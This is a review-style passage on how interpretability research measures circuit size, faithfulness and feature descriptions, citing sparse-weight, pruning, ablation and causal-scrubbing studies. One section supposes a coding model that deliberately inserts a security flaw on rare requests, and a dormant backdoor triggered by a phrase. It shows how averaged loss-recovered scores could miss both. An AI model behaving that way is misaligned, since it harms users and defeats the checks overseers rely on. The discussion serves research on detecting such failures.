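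**Active features.** With an SAE, or a built-in bottleneck like the ParityTransformer's, one can count the features active on an input. But a larger set of features can lower this count without making the network easier to understand. In the extreme case, a set with a separate feature for every possible input would need only one active feature at a time, but a person would have to learn billions of features.

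**Description length.** Counting the bits needed to list the active features accounts for the size of the set they come from. Picking one item out of M takes log₂ M bits, so listing 48 active features from a set of 30,000 takes about 15 bits each, or 714 in total. Listing 40 from a set of a million takes about 20 bits each, or 797 in total, so the second list takes more bits even though it has fewer features.

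The same idea applies to weights. Gao and colleagues note that the number of bits needed to say which weights are nonzero grows roughly as the number of nonzero weights times the logarithm of the total number of weights. A full description must also give their values. In a model with a million weights, naming one takes 20 bits. A circuit with 9 edges whose values each need 16 bits therefore takes 9 × (20 + 16) = 324 bits. A circuit with 12 edges whose values are each +1 or −1 takes 12 × (20 + 1) = 252 bits, so it is simpler by description length even though it has more edges.

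An experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests that this matters in practice. To make the nodes in a circuit easier to describe, they replaced each one with a node that could take only two values, then measured how much the task loss rose. The results were noisy, but the loss generally rose less in models with more nonzero weights, even though those models had larger circuits. Very sparse models may compensate for having few connections by storing more information in the exact strength of each activation.

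**Modularity** measures how cleanly a network splits into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. It does not measure how many groups there are. A model with large circuits that hardly overlap might be easier to study than one with small circuits that all share the same nodes, because a person could examine one circuit without considering the rest.

### Heads, neurons or weights

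The choice of unit can reverse a ranking of circuits by size. For example, one hypothetical circuit has 40 neurons in a single MLP layer, each with 5 connections, and another has 12 neurons in four layers, each with 50 connections. The second circuit has fewer neurons but more connections.

| Unit | First circuit | Second circuit | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 | 4 | First |
| Neurons | 40 | 12 | Second |
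| Weights | 200 | 600 | First |

Real comparisons show the same pattern. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a dense model's weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices, so that each unit between them reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The paper compares these units with a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate part of the model with sparse features. On a task where GPT-2 has to pick a number greater than an earlier one, the transcoder needed 184,320 edges to preserve the model's performance. The sparse units needed 12,303, though in a version that raised the model's overall loss slightly more.

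The transcoder looks much better when size is measured in features instead of edges. Each feature connects to 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so 48 features account for 184,320 edges. Yan and colleagues also tried an exact factorisation in which every unit has all 3,840 connections. On indirect object identification, it was competitive with the sparse units when size was measured in units, but not in edges. When they replaced a whole MLP layer instead of one matrix, the transcoder did as well as the sparse units in several comparisons by number of units.

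The choice of where to measure activations has an even larger effect. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, for example by choosing "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". Circuits built from the activations of neurons inside the MLP layers were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of those layers' output vectors. This is probably because, as in the earlier rotation example, the nonlinear function makes neurons natural units, whereas nothing similar ties a feature to one coordinate of the output.

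Earlier studies had used the output coordinates as their baseline and concluded that SAE features gave much smaller circuits. Arora and colleagues used neurons as the units instead, ranked them with a better method, and got almost perfect results with about 200 neurons, roughly as few as with SAE features. The choice of unit made a difference of a factor of 100, much larger than the factor of 16 that Gao and colleagues found between dense and sparse models. The nodes Gao and colleagues counted include residual channels, which, like output coordinates, are not natural units in a dense model, so some of the dense model's apparent complexity may come from measuring it in the wrong units.

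When the units are very coarse, a small circuit may just be a list of the parts that the model needs for everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers with circuits made of neurons, across six tasks and five models. With one search method, about 89% of the heads and layers in the circuit for a single example typically also appeared in the circuits for at least half of the other examples of that task. For neurons, the figure was about 4%. But removing a task's own circuit of heads and layers lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

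Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks. But so few neurons recur across examples that the circuit for a whole task leaves out most of what happens on any one example. Li and Subramani also found that two search methods gave quite different circuits for the same task. With heads and layers as units, the two circuits shared only 23% of their combined parts. A difference in size between two models is more convincing if it appears with more than one kind of unit and more than one search method.

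### What a small circuit can hide

Circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability, partly because a circuit's parts may do other jobs outside the task. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 edges in the full model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The circuit that measures how deeply a list is nested is smaller, with 7 nodes and 4 edges. But its channels have 283 edges in the full model, and the researchers simplified it by leaving out another 59 neurons and attention channels with 1,217 edges. They are optimistic that someone could find the string-closing circuit without prompts designed for the task, but doubt that the nesting circuit could be found this way.

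The parts may also be hard to understand individually. In the more complex circuits, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions. Some nodes carry information in how strongly they activate, such as one that takes different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. The automated search in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* found no reliable short description for most of the nonzero weights in such models.

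### Sparse weights without simpler circuits

If sparse weights were enough to make circuits small, we could get interpretable models with much less compute by training a dense model and then deleting most of its weights. This is called pruning the model, and it is different from pruning to find a circuit, which leaves the model unchanged. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, March 2026) tested the idea on vision transformers that sort photographs into 1,000 classes.

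Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained model, mainly those with the smallest product of weight and typical input, and then trained the model further to recover its accuracy. Accuracy stayed within a few points of the original 83.7% with 70% of the weights removed, but fell to about 62% with 90% removed. The extra training could change how interpretable a model is, so Zhang also gave an unpruned copy the same training.

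For each of 100 classes, Zhang used learned switches, as Gao and colleagues had, to find a small set of nodes, or circuit, that could reproduce the model's decision about whether an image belonged to the class. Zhang trained the circuits on the model's decisions rather than the correct labels, because a circuit trained on the labels could fix the model's mistakes instead of reproducing them. Zhang then trimmed the circuits until they reproduced their models equally well, which serves the same purpose as a loss threshold.

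| | Dense | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Weights in a circuit, relative to dense | 1 | About 1/3 | About 1/9 |
| Share of the model's remaining weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Share of the model's nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |

Zhang split each MLP layer into groups and added up the share of each group's connection strength that leaves the group. The modularity gap is how far this total falls below the total for the same network with shuffled weights, so a larger gap means a more modular network. Pruning roughly doubled the gap at 70% and nearly quadrupled it at 90%.

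The pruned models' circuits also contained far fewer weights, as expected, since removing 70% of the weights leaves about a third as many in almost any set of nodes. But these circuits had slightly more nodes than the dense model's. At 70% pruning, extra training alone accounted for some of the increase, and pruning added more. Circuits for different classes were also no more separate than in the dense model. In both the dense and pruned models, a typical circuit had about 11,000 of the model's 74,160 nodes, far more than anyone could read.

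These circuits do seem to capture something real. In a model pruned to 70% without any recovery training, Zhang put back only the deleted weights that lay inside a class's original circuit, which undid 93% of the total damage to the model's confidence in the right class. Putting back the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

The difference in circuit size is small and depends on how the search is done. Transformers rescale their activations at several points, so when a search switches off many nodes, the rescaling amplifies the rest. Zhang limited this amplification and found that, without the limit, pruned circuits can look smaller than dense ones. Showing the images in sorted rather than shuffled order also changed one model's apparent increase in circuit size from 1.5 to 6.1 percentage points. The error margins account for the choice of classes but not for variation between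 training runs. The safest conclusion is that pruning did not make the circuits smaller; the evidence is too weak to conclude that it reliably makes them larger.

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, had reported "sweet spots" at which pruned vision models were more interpretable. They used feature attribution, which marks the parts of an image that affect the output, so the two studies measured different things. Attribution scores can also improve when the attribution maps don't. One common score is computed by deleting the pixels marked as most important first and measuring how quickly the model loses confidence. Zhang found that pruned models did better on this score, but they also lost confidence faster when the pixels were deleted in random order, because the models were more fragile and their attribution maps were no better.

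Zhang's result does not contradict the 16-fold gap. Zhang suggests that the results differ because Gao and colleagues' models had to learn with few connections, while pruning removes connections from a computation that a dense network has already organised. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this explanation. The two studies also have different main scores. If Zhang had counted only edges, the pruned models would have looked three to nine times simpler. Comparisons of sparse and dense models should therefore count nodes as well as edges, and check whether the sparse model's circuits are smaller by more than its lower total number of weights would explain.

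## Checking that the mechanism found is the one the model uses

Gao and colleagues search for the smallest set of nodes that performs a task well. The nodes could meet this goal without doing the same job in the circuit as in the full model. A large network has so many subsets of nodes that some may perform well by accident. Similar searches have found subsets that perform vision tasks well inside untrained networks with random weights.

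Suppose four nodes add to the score for the right answer on a set of prompts:

| Node A | Node B | Node C | Node D | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +3 | −2 | −1 | 2 |

B, C and D happen to cancel out on these prompts, so node A alone gives the same score as the full model, 2, and looks like the whole mechanism. On a prompt where C is inactive, the full model scores 4 and the circuit containing only A still scores 2.

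### Keeping the circuit and removing it

A circuit is *sufficient* if the model still performs the task when researchers ablate everything else. It is *necessary* if the model fails when they ablate only the circuit. Yan and colleagues measure both with Q, the average logit of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones:

sufficiency = Q(circuit only) / Q(full model)

necessity drop = Q(full model) − Q(model without the circuit)

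Node A passes both tests. Its sufficiency is 2/2, or 100%, and removing it lowers the score from 2 to 0. So passing both tests doesn't rule out a chance cancellation.

Removing a circuit from the model can show that the circuit is incomplete. If either of two components can do a job alone, a circuit with only one of them is sufficient but not necessary, because the model can still use the other. Gao and colleagues report that removing their circuits severely harms the model's performance on the tasks. But when Yan and colleagues trained their own weight-sparse version of GPT-2, they found that removing the circuit made almost no difference or even improved the score on two of four tasks.

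This is a good reason to report necessity separately for each task. It doesn't refute Gao and colleagues, because Yan and colleagues chose nodes by their estimated effect on the score, a method that Gao and colleagues had found much worse than learned switches.

### Faithfulness as a number

The usual measure of faithfulness compares the circuit with both the full model and a model in which everything is ablated. Mueller and colleagues write it as

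f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference in logits between the right answer and a wrong one, C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. If m is 4 for the full network, 2 for the fully ablated network and 3 for the circuit, then f = (3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 0.5. The formula subtracts 2 because that much of the difference remains when no component is working, so it shouldn't be credited to the circuit. Dividing 3 by 4 would include it and give 0.75.

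Faithfulness can exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, and two circuits in another model with only 0.07 and 0.23. The first circuit favours the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, perhaps because it leaves out parts that weaken this preference. This may not matter for finding the parts that help with a task, but it should matter to anyone trying to explain the model's behaviour.

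Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores in their benchmark, MIB. Both plot faithfulness against k, the share of the model's edges in the circuit:

- The **integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR)** is the area under the curve, ∫ f(C_k) dk. Higher is better.
- The **integrated circuit-model distance (CMD)** is the area between the curve and 1, ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk. Zero is best.

They can rank two methods in opposite orders. Here are invented results, with straight lines between the measured points:

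| Share of edges | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPR | 0.85 | 1.13 |
| CMD (from the gaps at these sizes) | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Method 2 scores better on circuit performance ratio (CPR) but worse on circuit-model distance (CMD) because its circuit outperforms the full model. CMD is the better score for checking whether a circuit matches the model.

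Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. Circuits with more than half of the edges make up half of the range of k, and those with less than 1% of the edges make up a hundredth of it. For a circuit small enough to read, faithfulness at that size is a better measure than the total area.

Faithfulness is also usually a ratio of averages. If the full model scores 2 on each of two prompts and the circuit scores 4 on one and 0 on the other, f can still be 1 because both average 2. Comparing the circuit's score with the model's on each prompt would reveal the mismatch.

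### How the ablation changes the answer

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that seemingly minor details of the ablation can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. For example, the researchers who discovered the best-known circuit for indirect object identification defined it as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole nodes. Ablating a node changes what it sends to every later component, whereas ablating an edge changes the input to only one.

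The replacement value determines what information the ablation removes. An average over similar sentences removes whatever differs between them, such as the names, but keeps what they share, such as the grammar. A *resample* ablation takes the value from the same node on another input. If that input differs in only one name, the circuit only has to account for how the model chooses between the two names.

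In Gao and colleagues' variable-tracking task, for example, the two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them leaves the name intact. A circuit can then score well without the part that copies the name to where the model needs it. They found it much easier to get good scores this way, but the circuits were unsatisfying.

### The Anthropic Fellows replication

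In early 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research programme at the AI company Anthropic, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment on models trained on simple stories. There were three tasks:

- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence
- choosing "him" or "her" in a simplified form of indirect object identification, with two names
- ending a sentence with a question mark or a full stop

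The main result mostly held up. On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. In one, a node that suppressed "him" was positive if the first name was female and negative if it was male.

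The researcher then tested whether the circuits matched the models they came from, and found several problems.

**The search could solve a nonsense task.** The researcher changed the first task so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which means a typical probability above 95% on the "right" word. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. This threefold difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still few enough that someone might have accepted the circuit as a real mechanism.

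**The circuit lost an attention pattern.** In the full model, one attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the name. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every token. It could still copy the name because the search had kept only value nodes that were strongly active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere. The circuit therefore didn't show how the full model finds the name.

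Some nodes behaved differently in the circuits than in the full model. One node was negative on female names in its circuit but positive on male names in the full model. In its circuit, another node tracked the gender of the first name, but in the full model its activation at the end of the sentence didn't depend on that name. A node in a third circuit distinguished questions from statements there but not in the full model.

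**Circuits generalised differently from the model.** In the two-name task, prompts look like "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged", and the right continuation is "her". During the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so two rules worked equally well: match the gender of the first name, or pick the opposite gender to the second. If both names are female, the first rule gives "her" and the second gives "him".

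The full model got 89% of the opposite-gender prompts right and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it must have mostly been matching the first name. The researcher ran the search 100 times with different random starting points and data orders, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. These circuits had the same task loss as the good ones but used a rule that the model mostly didn't use.

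The search included no same-gender prompts, so it had no basis for selecting the right rule. Including them would probably have prevented many of these failures, but on an unfamiliar task, nobody knows in advance which prompts will distinguish the model's rule from other rules. Researchers can check for disagreement between runs as a warning sign without knowing the model's rule, and doing so requires only more compute.

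### Loopholes in normalisation and zero ablation

Part of the problem comes from layer normalisation, which divides activations by their overall size and so amplifies the nodes the search leaves on. Suppose the full model's final activations have an overall size of 10, of which 5 points towards the right answer. After normalisation, the signal is 0.5. Now suppose a circuit keeps only a tenth of the signal, or 0.5 before normalisation, but removes so much else that the overall size falls to 1. Its signal after normalisation is also 0.5, so the circuit appears to do as well as the full model.

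To close this loophole, the researcher recorded the divisor in the full model and used it in the circuit as well. In the example, the circuit's signal would be only 0.5/10, or 0.05. Freezing the divisors made the circuits much larger at a given loss. It also made them generalise better to same-gender prompts in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one, which surprised the researcher. The search settings may have been lucky for one model and unlucky for the other, but freezing the normalisation clearly isn't a complete solution.

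The loophole can also affect two models unequally, so Zhang never let the divisor fall below its value in the full model. Zhang measured agreement between a circuit and its model with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When Zhang allowed the amplification again, κ fell from 0.78 to 0.63 for the dense model's circuits, but only from 0.74 to 0.70 for circuits from a model with 90% of its weights removed.

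The choice between zero and average ablation raises a similar problem. In the replication, setting nodes to zero usually gave much smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, so the researcher used zero for the rest of the project. With averages, even the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name had around 100 nodes. The researcher later thought the larger circuits might have been more faithful.

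A likely reason is that zeroing a node can add a signal as well as remove one. For example, zeroing a node that always favours "he" shifts the model towards "she" on every prompt. The search can use such shifts to correct the circuit's output, and average ablation produces fewer of them.

Gao and colleagues argue that average ablation is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because unusual activations should harm performance much more often than help it. This is reasonable for an ablation chosen at random, but their search tries many combinations of ablations and keeps those that lower the loss, so it can find the rare combinations that help. The nonsense task was solved with zero ablation, so repeating it with average ablation would show how much this problem affects their own results.

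### Causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues say that full confidence in their circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes this test. Researchers must state what each part of a network computes as well as which parts matter, then swap activations between all inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right.

Suppose a network takes three numbers. According to a hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D checks whether A or B found a number greater than 3. Under this hypothesis, part C is irrelevant.

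| Input | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6, 7) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (8, 0, 4) | Yes | No | Yes |

If the hypothesis is right, A's activation on the second input can replace its activation on the first without harming performance, because the answer is "yes" for both. The same is true of D but not of B. C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, choosing a random permitted replacement at each step, so a single run combines many swaps. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, which makes the test harder to pass. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's swaps in Casper's challenge were a test of this kind.

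Replacing a module's activation with one from another input avoids a problem with using zero or an average. An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical network trained with some modules randomly switched off, so that a backup has learned to take over whenever a particular module outputs zero. Setting that module to zero would activate the backup and make the module look useless. An activation from another input looks normal, so the backup stays inactive and performance falls, correctly showing that the network uses the module.

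Redwood's score is the share of loss recovered:

(shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − model's loss)

The scrubbed loss is the loss after all the swaps, and the shuffled loss is the model's loss when the right answers are randomly reassigned among the inputs. Redwood tested explanations of two small transformers. One classified brackets as balanced or unbalanced, partly by checking the nesting depth. A partial account of its attention heads recovered 88% of the loss, but a more specific one recovered only 72%. The other transformer had induction heads, which continue repeated text, as in the earlier "Aunt Sally" example. The simple textbook account of these heads recovered only 35%. After Redwood allowed the heads to compare three consecutive tokens and made other corrections, the account recovered 86%.

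One of the method's authors later wrote of these percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." They are hard to interpret because 0% doesn't correspond to knowing nothing. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on a balanced yes-or-no task. Its loss is 0.01, and its shuffled loss is about 2.31, because after shuffling it is confidently wrong half the time. Always answering 50–50 would give a loss of 0.69, which counts as recovering 70%. Swapped activations usually leave a model more confident than 50–50, but the example shows that 70% can mean very little.

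Causal scrubbing has other limits:

- It can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data. If every prompt with a female first name also had a male second name, it could not tell which name a node tracks.
- It can't test a swap if no other input has the required property, and it refuses swaps between values that are only approximately equal.
- It can accept an incomplete explanation. For example, if a model has one part that uses a rule of thumb and another that restrains it, leaving out the restraint can make the rule of thumb seem to explain more than it does.
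- It can be expensive, because the number of paths through a network grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues describe tests based on separate paths as often intractable.

Gao and colleagues' circuits do not fully pass this test. Activations that should have meant the same thing were not always interchangeable, and early experiments showed that replacing unused nodes with random real activations was much harder than replacing them with averages. Few researchers have adopted the method since, though one who applied a version of it to the modular-addition networks found that the explanation held up quite well. The author who doubted the numbers thinks that nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and that the method's low scores are one reason others avoid it.

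### Random ablations and harder prompts

A cheaper check is to ablate only some of the nodes outside the circuit and vary which ones. In the example with four nodes, keeping A and choosing a random subset of B, C and D gives these scores:

| Other nodes kept | None | B | C | D | B, C | B, D | C, D | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 2 |

Only two of the eight scores match the full model's. If B, C and D were irrelevant, all eight would match. An adversary choosing the worst subset would keep C and D, making the score negative and the model's answer wrong.

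Researchers who break a model's weights into simpler components have seen similar cancellations and now train against random or adversarial ablations. An adversary that is too powerful can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise on a particular input, so they make the adversary use one set of ablations for a whole batch of inputs. They suggest that this approach also removes the need to freeze the normalisation, but nobody has reported using it to repeat the comparison between sparse and dense models.

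Another check is to test the circuit on held-out prompts. Yan and colleagues choose a circuit and compute its average activations on one set of prompts, then measure sufficiency and necessity on another. This catches circuits that fit only the examples used to choose them, but it would not have caught the wrong pronoun rule if both sets contained only opposite-gender names. So the test set also needs prompts on which plausible rules give different answers. The circuit should match the full model's answers on these prompts, including its mistakes, because a circuit that corrects them is also unfaithful.

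Comparing the circuit with a list of the model's most important nodes is less reliable. In the replication, the researcher ablated each node separately and checked how many of the 20 whose ablation did the most damage were in the circuit. Every circuit examined did badly on this test. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no obvious meaning, so they may just have kept the other activations in their normal range.

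### What the replication leaves standing

The replication is strong evidence that the search can return false circuits, but it is not evidence against training models with sparse weights. The sparse models usually did have smaller circuits, and the same search could return false circuits for dense models too. Gao and colleagues also used one of their circuits to predict mistakes that the full model then made, which is better evidence that the circuit is faithful than its small size is.

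The 16-fold gap might change under a stricter search. There is no particular reason to expect that closing the loopholes would enlarge all circuits by the same factor, and Zhang's results suggest that the effect can differ between models. A fair test would use a search that penalises unfaithfulness to find circuits in both kinds of model, then compare their sizes at equal faithfulness as well as equal loss. Until someone does this, the gap is best described as a difference in the size of the smallest circuit that *can* perform a task, which may not be the circuit the model uses.

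### Rare behaviour and the share of loss recovered

An explanation that recovers nearly all of the loss can still miss the behaviour that matters most, because the score is an average. Suppose a coding model writes sound code for 9,999 requests out of 10,000 and deliberately inserts a security flaw in the other. Someone explains it as a model that always tries to write sound code. If this explanation predicts the model's output perfectly on the ordinary requests and has a loss of 10 on the remaining one, its average loss is 0.001. With a baseline loss of 4, it recovers 99.975% of the loss. If the test data doesn't include the harmful request, it recovers 100%.

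Some researchers reply that explaining 99.9% of a capable model's loss in terms a person can understand would still be a great achievement. If the model often reasoned about when to misbehave, a real explanation of its ordinary behaviour would probably have to include that reasoning. The argument is plausible, but only for explanations that have passed a test of the model's internals, such as causal scrubbing. An explanation like "it tries to write sound code" predicts the outputs well without describing any mechanism. The argument also doesn't cover a backdoor that stays inactive until a particular phrase appears, since explaining the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs wouldn't require including it.

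Reporting the worst cases and scoring important categories of input separately would help, because a failure on one request in 10,000 is obvious when that request has its own row in the results. But researchers can only do this for inputs they thought to include.

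## Scoring how well people and language models can describe a network's parts

A small, faithful circuit is still hard to use if nobody can say what its nodes do, so researchers also score how well a person or a language model can describe a network's parts. In most of these tests, the person or model studies examples of what a part does, forms an idea of its role, and uses that idea to predict new cases.

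### Predicting the model's output

In the most direct test, people predict the output of a whole model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran randomised experiments of this kind with 3,800 participants in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Each participant saw details of New York apartments, such as floor area and number of bathrooms, and guessed what price a linear model would predict. One version of the model used two of the details and the other used all eight, and participants saw either the model's coefficients or only its predictions. After rounding, both versions predicted the same price for every apartment, so only the presentation differed.

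As expected, people who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at guessing the model's predictions. But in a follow-up analysis of the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients did worse than every other group, including those who saw none. Showing how a model works can therefore make its predictions harder to guess if there is too much to read.

The people who saw no coefficients had practised on ten apartments, and could guess that the model would put a higher price on a larger one. Any study of this kind needs a group like this, because without it we can't tell how much of a good score comes from seeing inside the model rather than from seeing its outputs.

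Seeing the coefficients did not make people better at using the model either. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were far too high. In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients were less likely to correct these prices. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note pointing out the odd layouts, the difference almost disappeared, which suggests the coefficients had distracted people from the apartments themselves.

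Nobody can read billions of coefficients, so tests on large neural networks usually take one unit or feature at a time.

### Picking the image that activates a unit

In the earlier study of nine image classifiers, participants saw example images for a unit and chose which of two new images would activate it more. Testing 767 units this way cost at least $12,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that judges how similar two images look. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

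p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

Δ₊ is the average similarity between the image that actually activates the unit and the strongly activating examples, minus that image's average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Δ₋ is the same difference for the other image. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and α sets how confident the program is.

Suppose the right image has a similarity of 0.70 to the strong examples and 0.40 to the weak ones, so Δ₊ is 0.30. The other image has similarities of 0.45 and 0.50, so Δ₋ is −0.05. With α = 6, p is σ(2.1), or 0.89. The unit's machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 such choices.

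This score closely matches the human results. Across models, the correlation between the two averages was 0.98. Across single units it was 0.80, and even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.82, because only about 30 people had judged each unit and their answers varied by chance. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to pick, from the untested units in two networks, those predicted to be easiest and hardest. 236 new participants did best on the units predicted to be easiest and worst on those predicted to be hardest.

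The program made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 models, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.54. Within a single training run, the score also jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then fell as accuracy improved. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones. Anyone who maximised this score without an accuracy threshold would stop training after one pass.

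The network also scored above chance before any training, apparently because many of its units responded to colour, so a score above 50% is not evidence that a network has learned anything. The main version of the score uses only the most and least activating images, as the human study did, and people did much worse on less extreme ones. The program also compares only how images look, so it could give a low score to a unit that responds to anything found in a kitchen, even though a person could easily describe that unit.

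### Descriptions written by language models

For language models, the usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run a large amount of text through the network and collect passages that strongly activate the feature.
2. Ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common.
3. Give the description and some new passages to a second language model, which predicts where the feature is active.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

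*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of the third step. In *simulation*, the second model predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real values. In *detection*, it predicts only which passages activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens activate the feature. Simulation came first but takes a lot of compute, so most recent studies use the other two.

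*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses detection. One language model writes a description of each feature from up to 15 passages. A second model then uses the description to classify 100 passages, 50 that activate the feature to varying degrees and 50 random ones that don't. The score is the share it classifies correctly.

The choice of inactive passages matters a great deal. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, report a neuron that seems to respond to numbers only when they count people. Suppose a language model describes it simply as "numbers". All 50 active passages contain a number, so the second model gets them right. If 10 of the 50 random passages also contain a number, it gets those wrong, and the score is 90%. Now replace the random passages with 50 that contain numbers of other things, such as prices. The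 second model gets every one of them wrong, and the score drops to 50%. With some invented results for a better description, the comparison looks like this:

| Description | Score with random inactive passages | Score with passages about other numbers |
|---|---|---|
| "Numbers" | (50 + 40)/100 = 90% | (50 + 0)/100 = 50% |
| "Numbers of people" | (48 + 49)/100 = 97% | (48 + 45)/100 = 93% |

Testing equal numbers of active and inactive passages also doesn't reflect how rarely most features are active. Suppose the neuron is active in one passage in a thousand, and a fifth of the other passages contain numbers. The description "numbers" still scores 90% on the easy test, but across all passages it gives about 200 false alarms for every correct hit.

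In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have a language model test its own descriptions of a network's features. For each description, the model writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the network, and revises the description based on the results. The model first described one feature as responding to expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but the tests showed that it responded mainly to informal French.

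After up to four revisions, a revised description was best for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model. This is weaker evidence for revising than it seems, because even if four revisions were exactly as good as the original, one of them would come first about 80% of the time. A cleaner test would compare the original with only the final revision, on passages not used for revising.

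### Designing a network for a good score

Once researchers can score descriptions, they can also design networks to score well. An early attempt at Anthropic shows what can go wrong. Elhage and colleagues wanted each neuron in a transformer to represent a single feature, so they replaced the usual activation function with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons. Softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1, and gives most of the total to the largest values. Multiplying each input by its share preserves a feature concentrated in one neuron but shrinks one spread over many.

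Models with this change performed like ordinary models that were 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by following the SoLU with layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the activations to a standard average and spread. The new models then matched ordinary ones at every size, up to 50 billion parameters, and in most cases their losses differed by about 0.01 nats or less.

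To compare interpretability, some of the authors looked at 60 neurons from each model, in random order and without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two reading about 20 passages that strongly activated it. If a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations, they marked the neuron interpretable. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons marked interpretable rose from about 35% with the usual activation function to about 60% with SoLU. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

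This looked like a large gain in interpretability at almost no cost in accuracy, but Elhage and colleagues themselves found a problem. Layer normalisation can restore the features that SoLU shrinks. A small calculation with four neurons shows how:

| | Feature in one neuron | Feature spread over four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| After SoLU | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) |
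| After layer normalisation | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

The evaluators looked at activations after SoLU but before normalisation. At that point, the spread-out feature never exceeds 0.44, so it would rarely appear among a neuron's strongest activations. But the next layer receives it at full strength.

The trained models seem to have used this route. One author sorted about a thousand activations of a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After normalisation, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. This is only modest evidence, because he sorted them informally and knew which activations were which. The recovery in performance also suggests this, since it came with a change that let the network use spread-out features again. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, because they could understand many more neurons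 than before. But they warned that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations might wrongly believe they had seen every feature.

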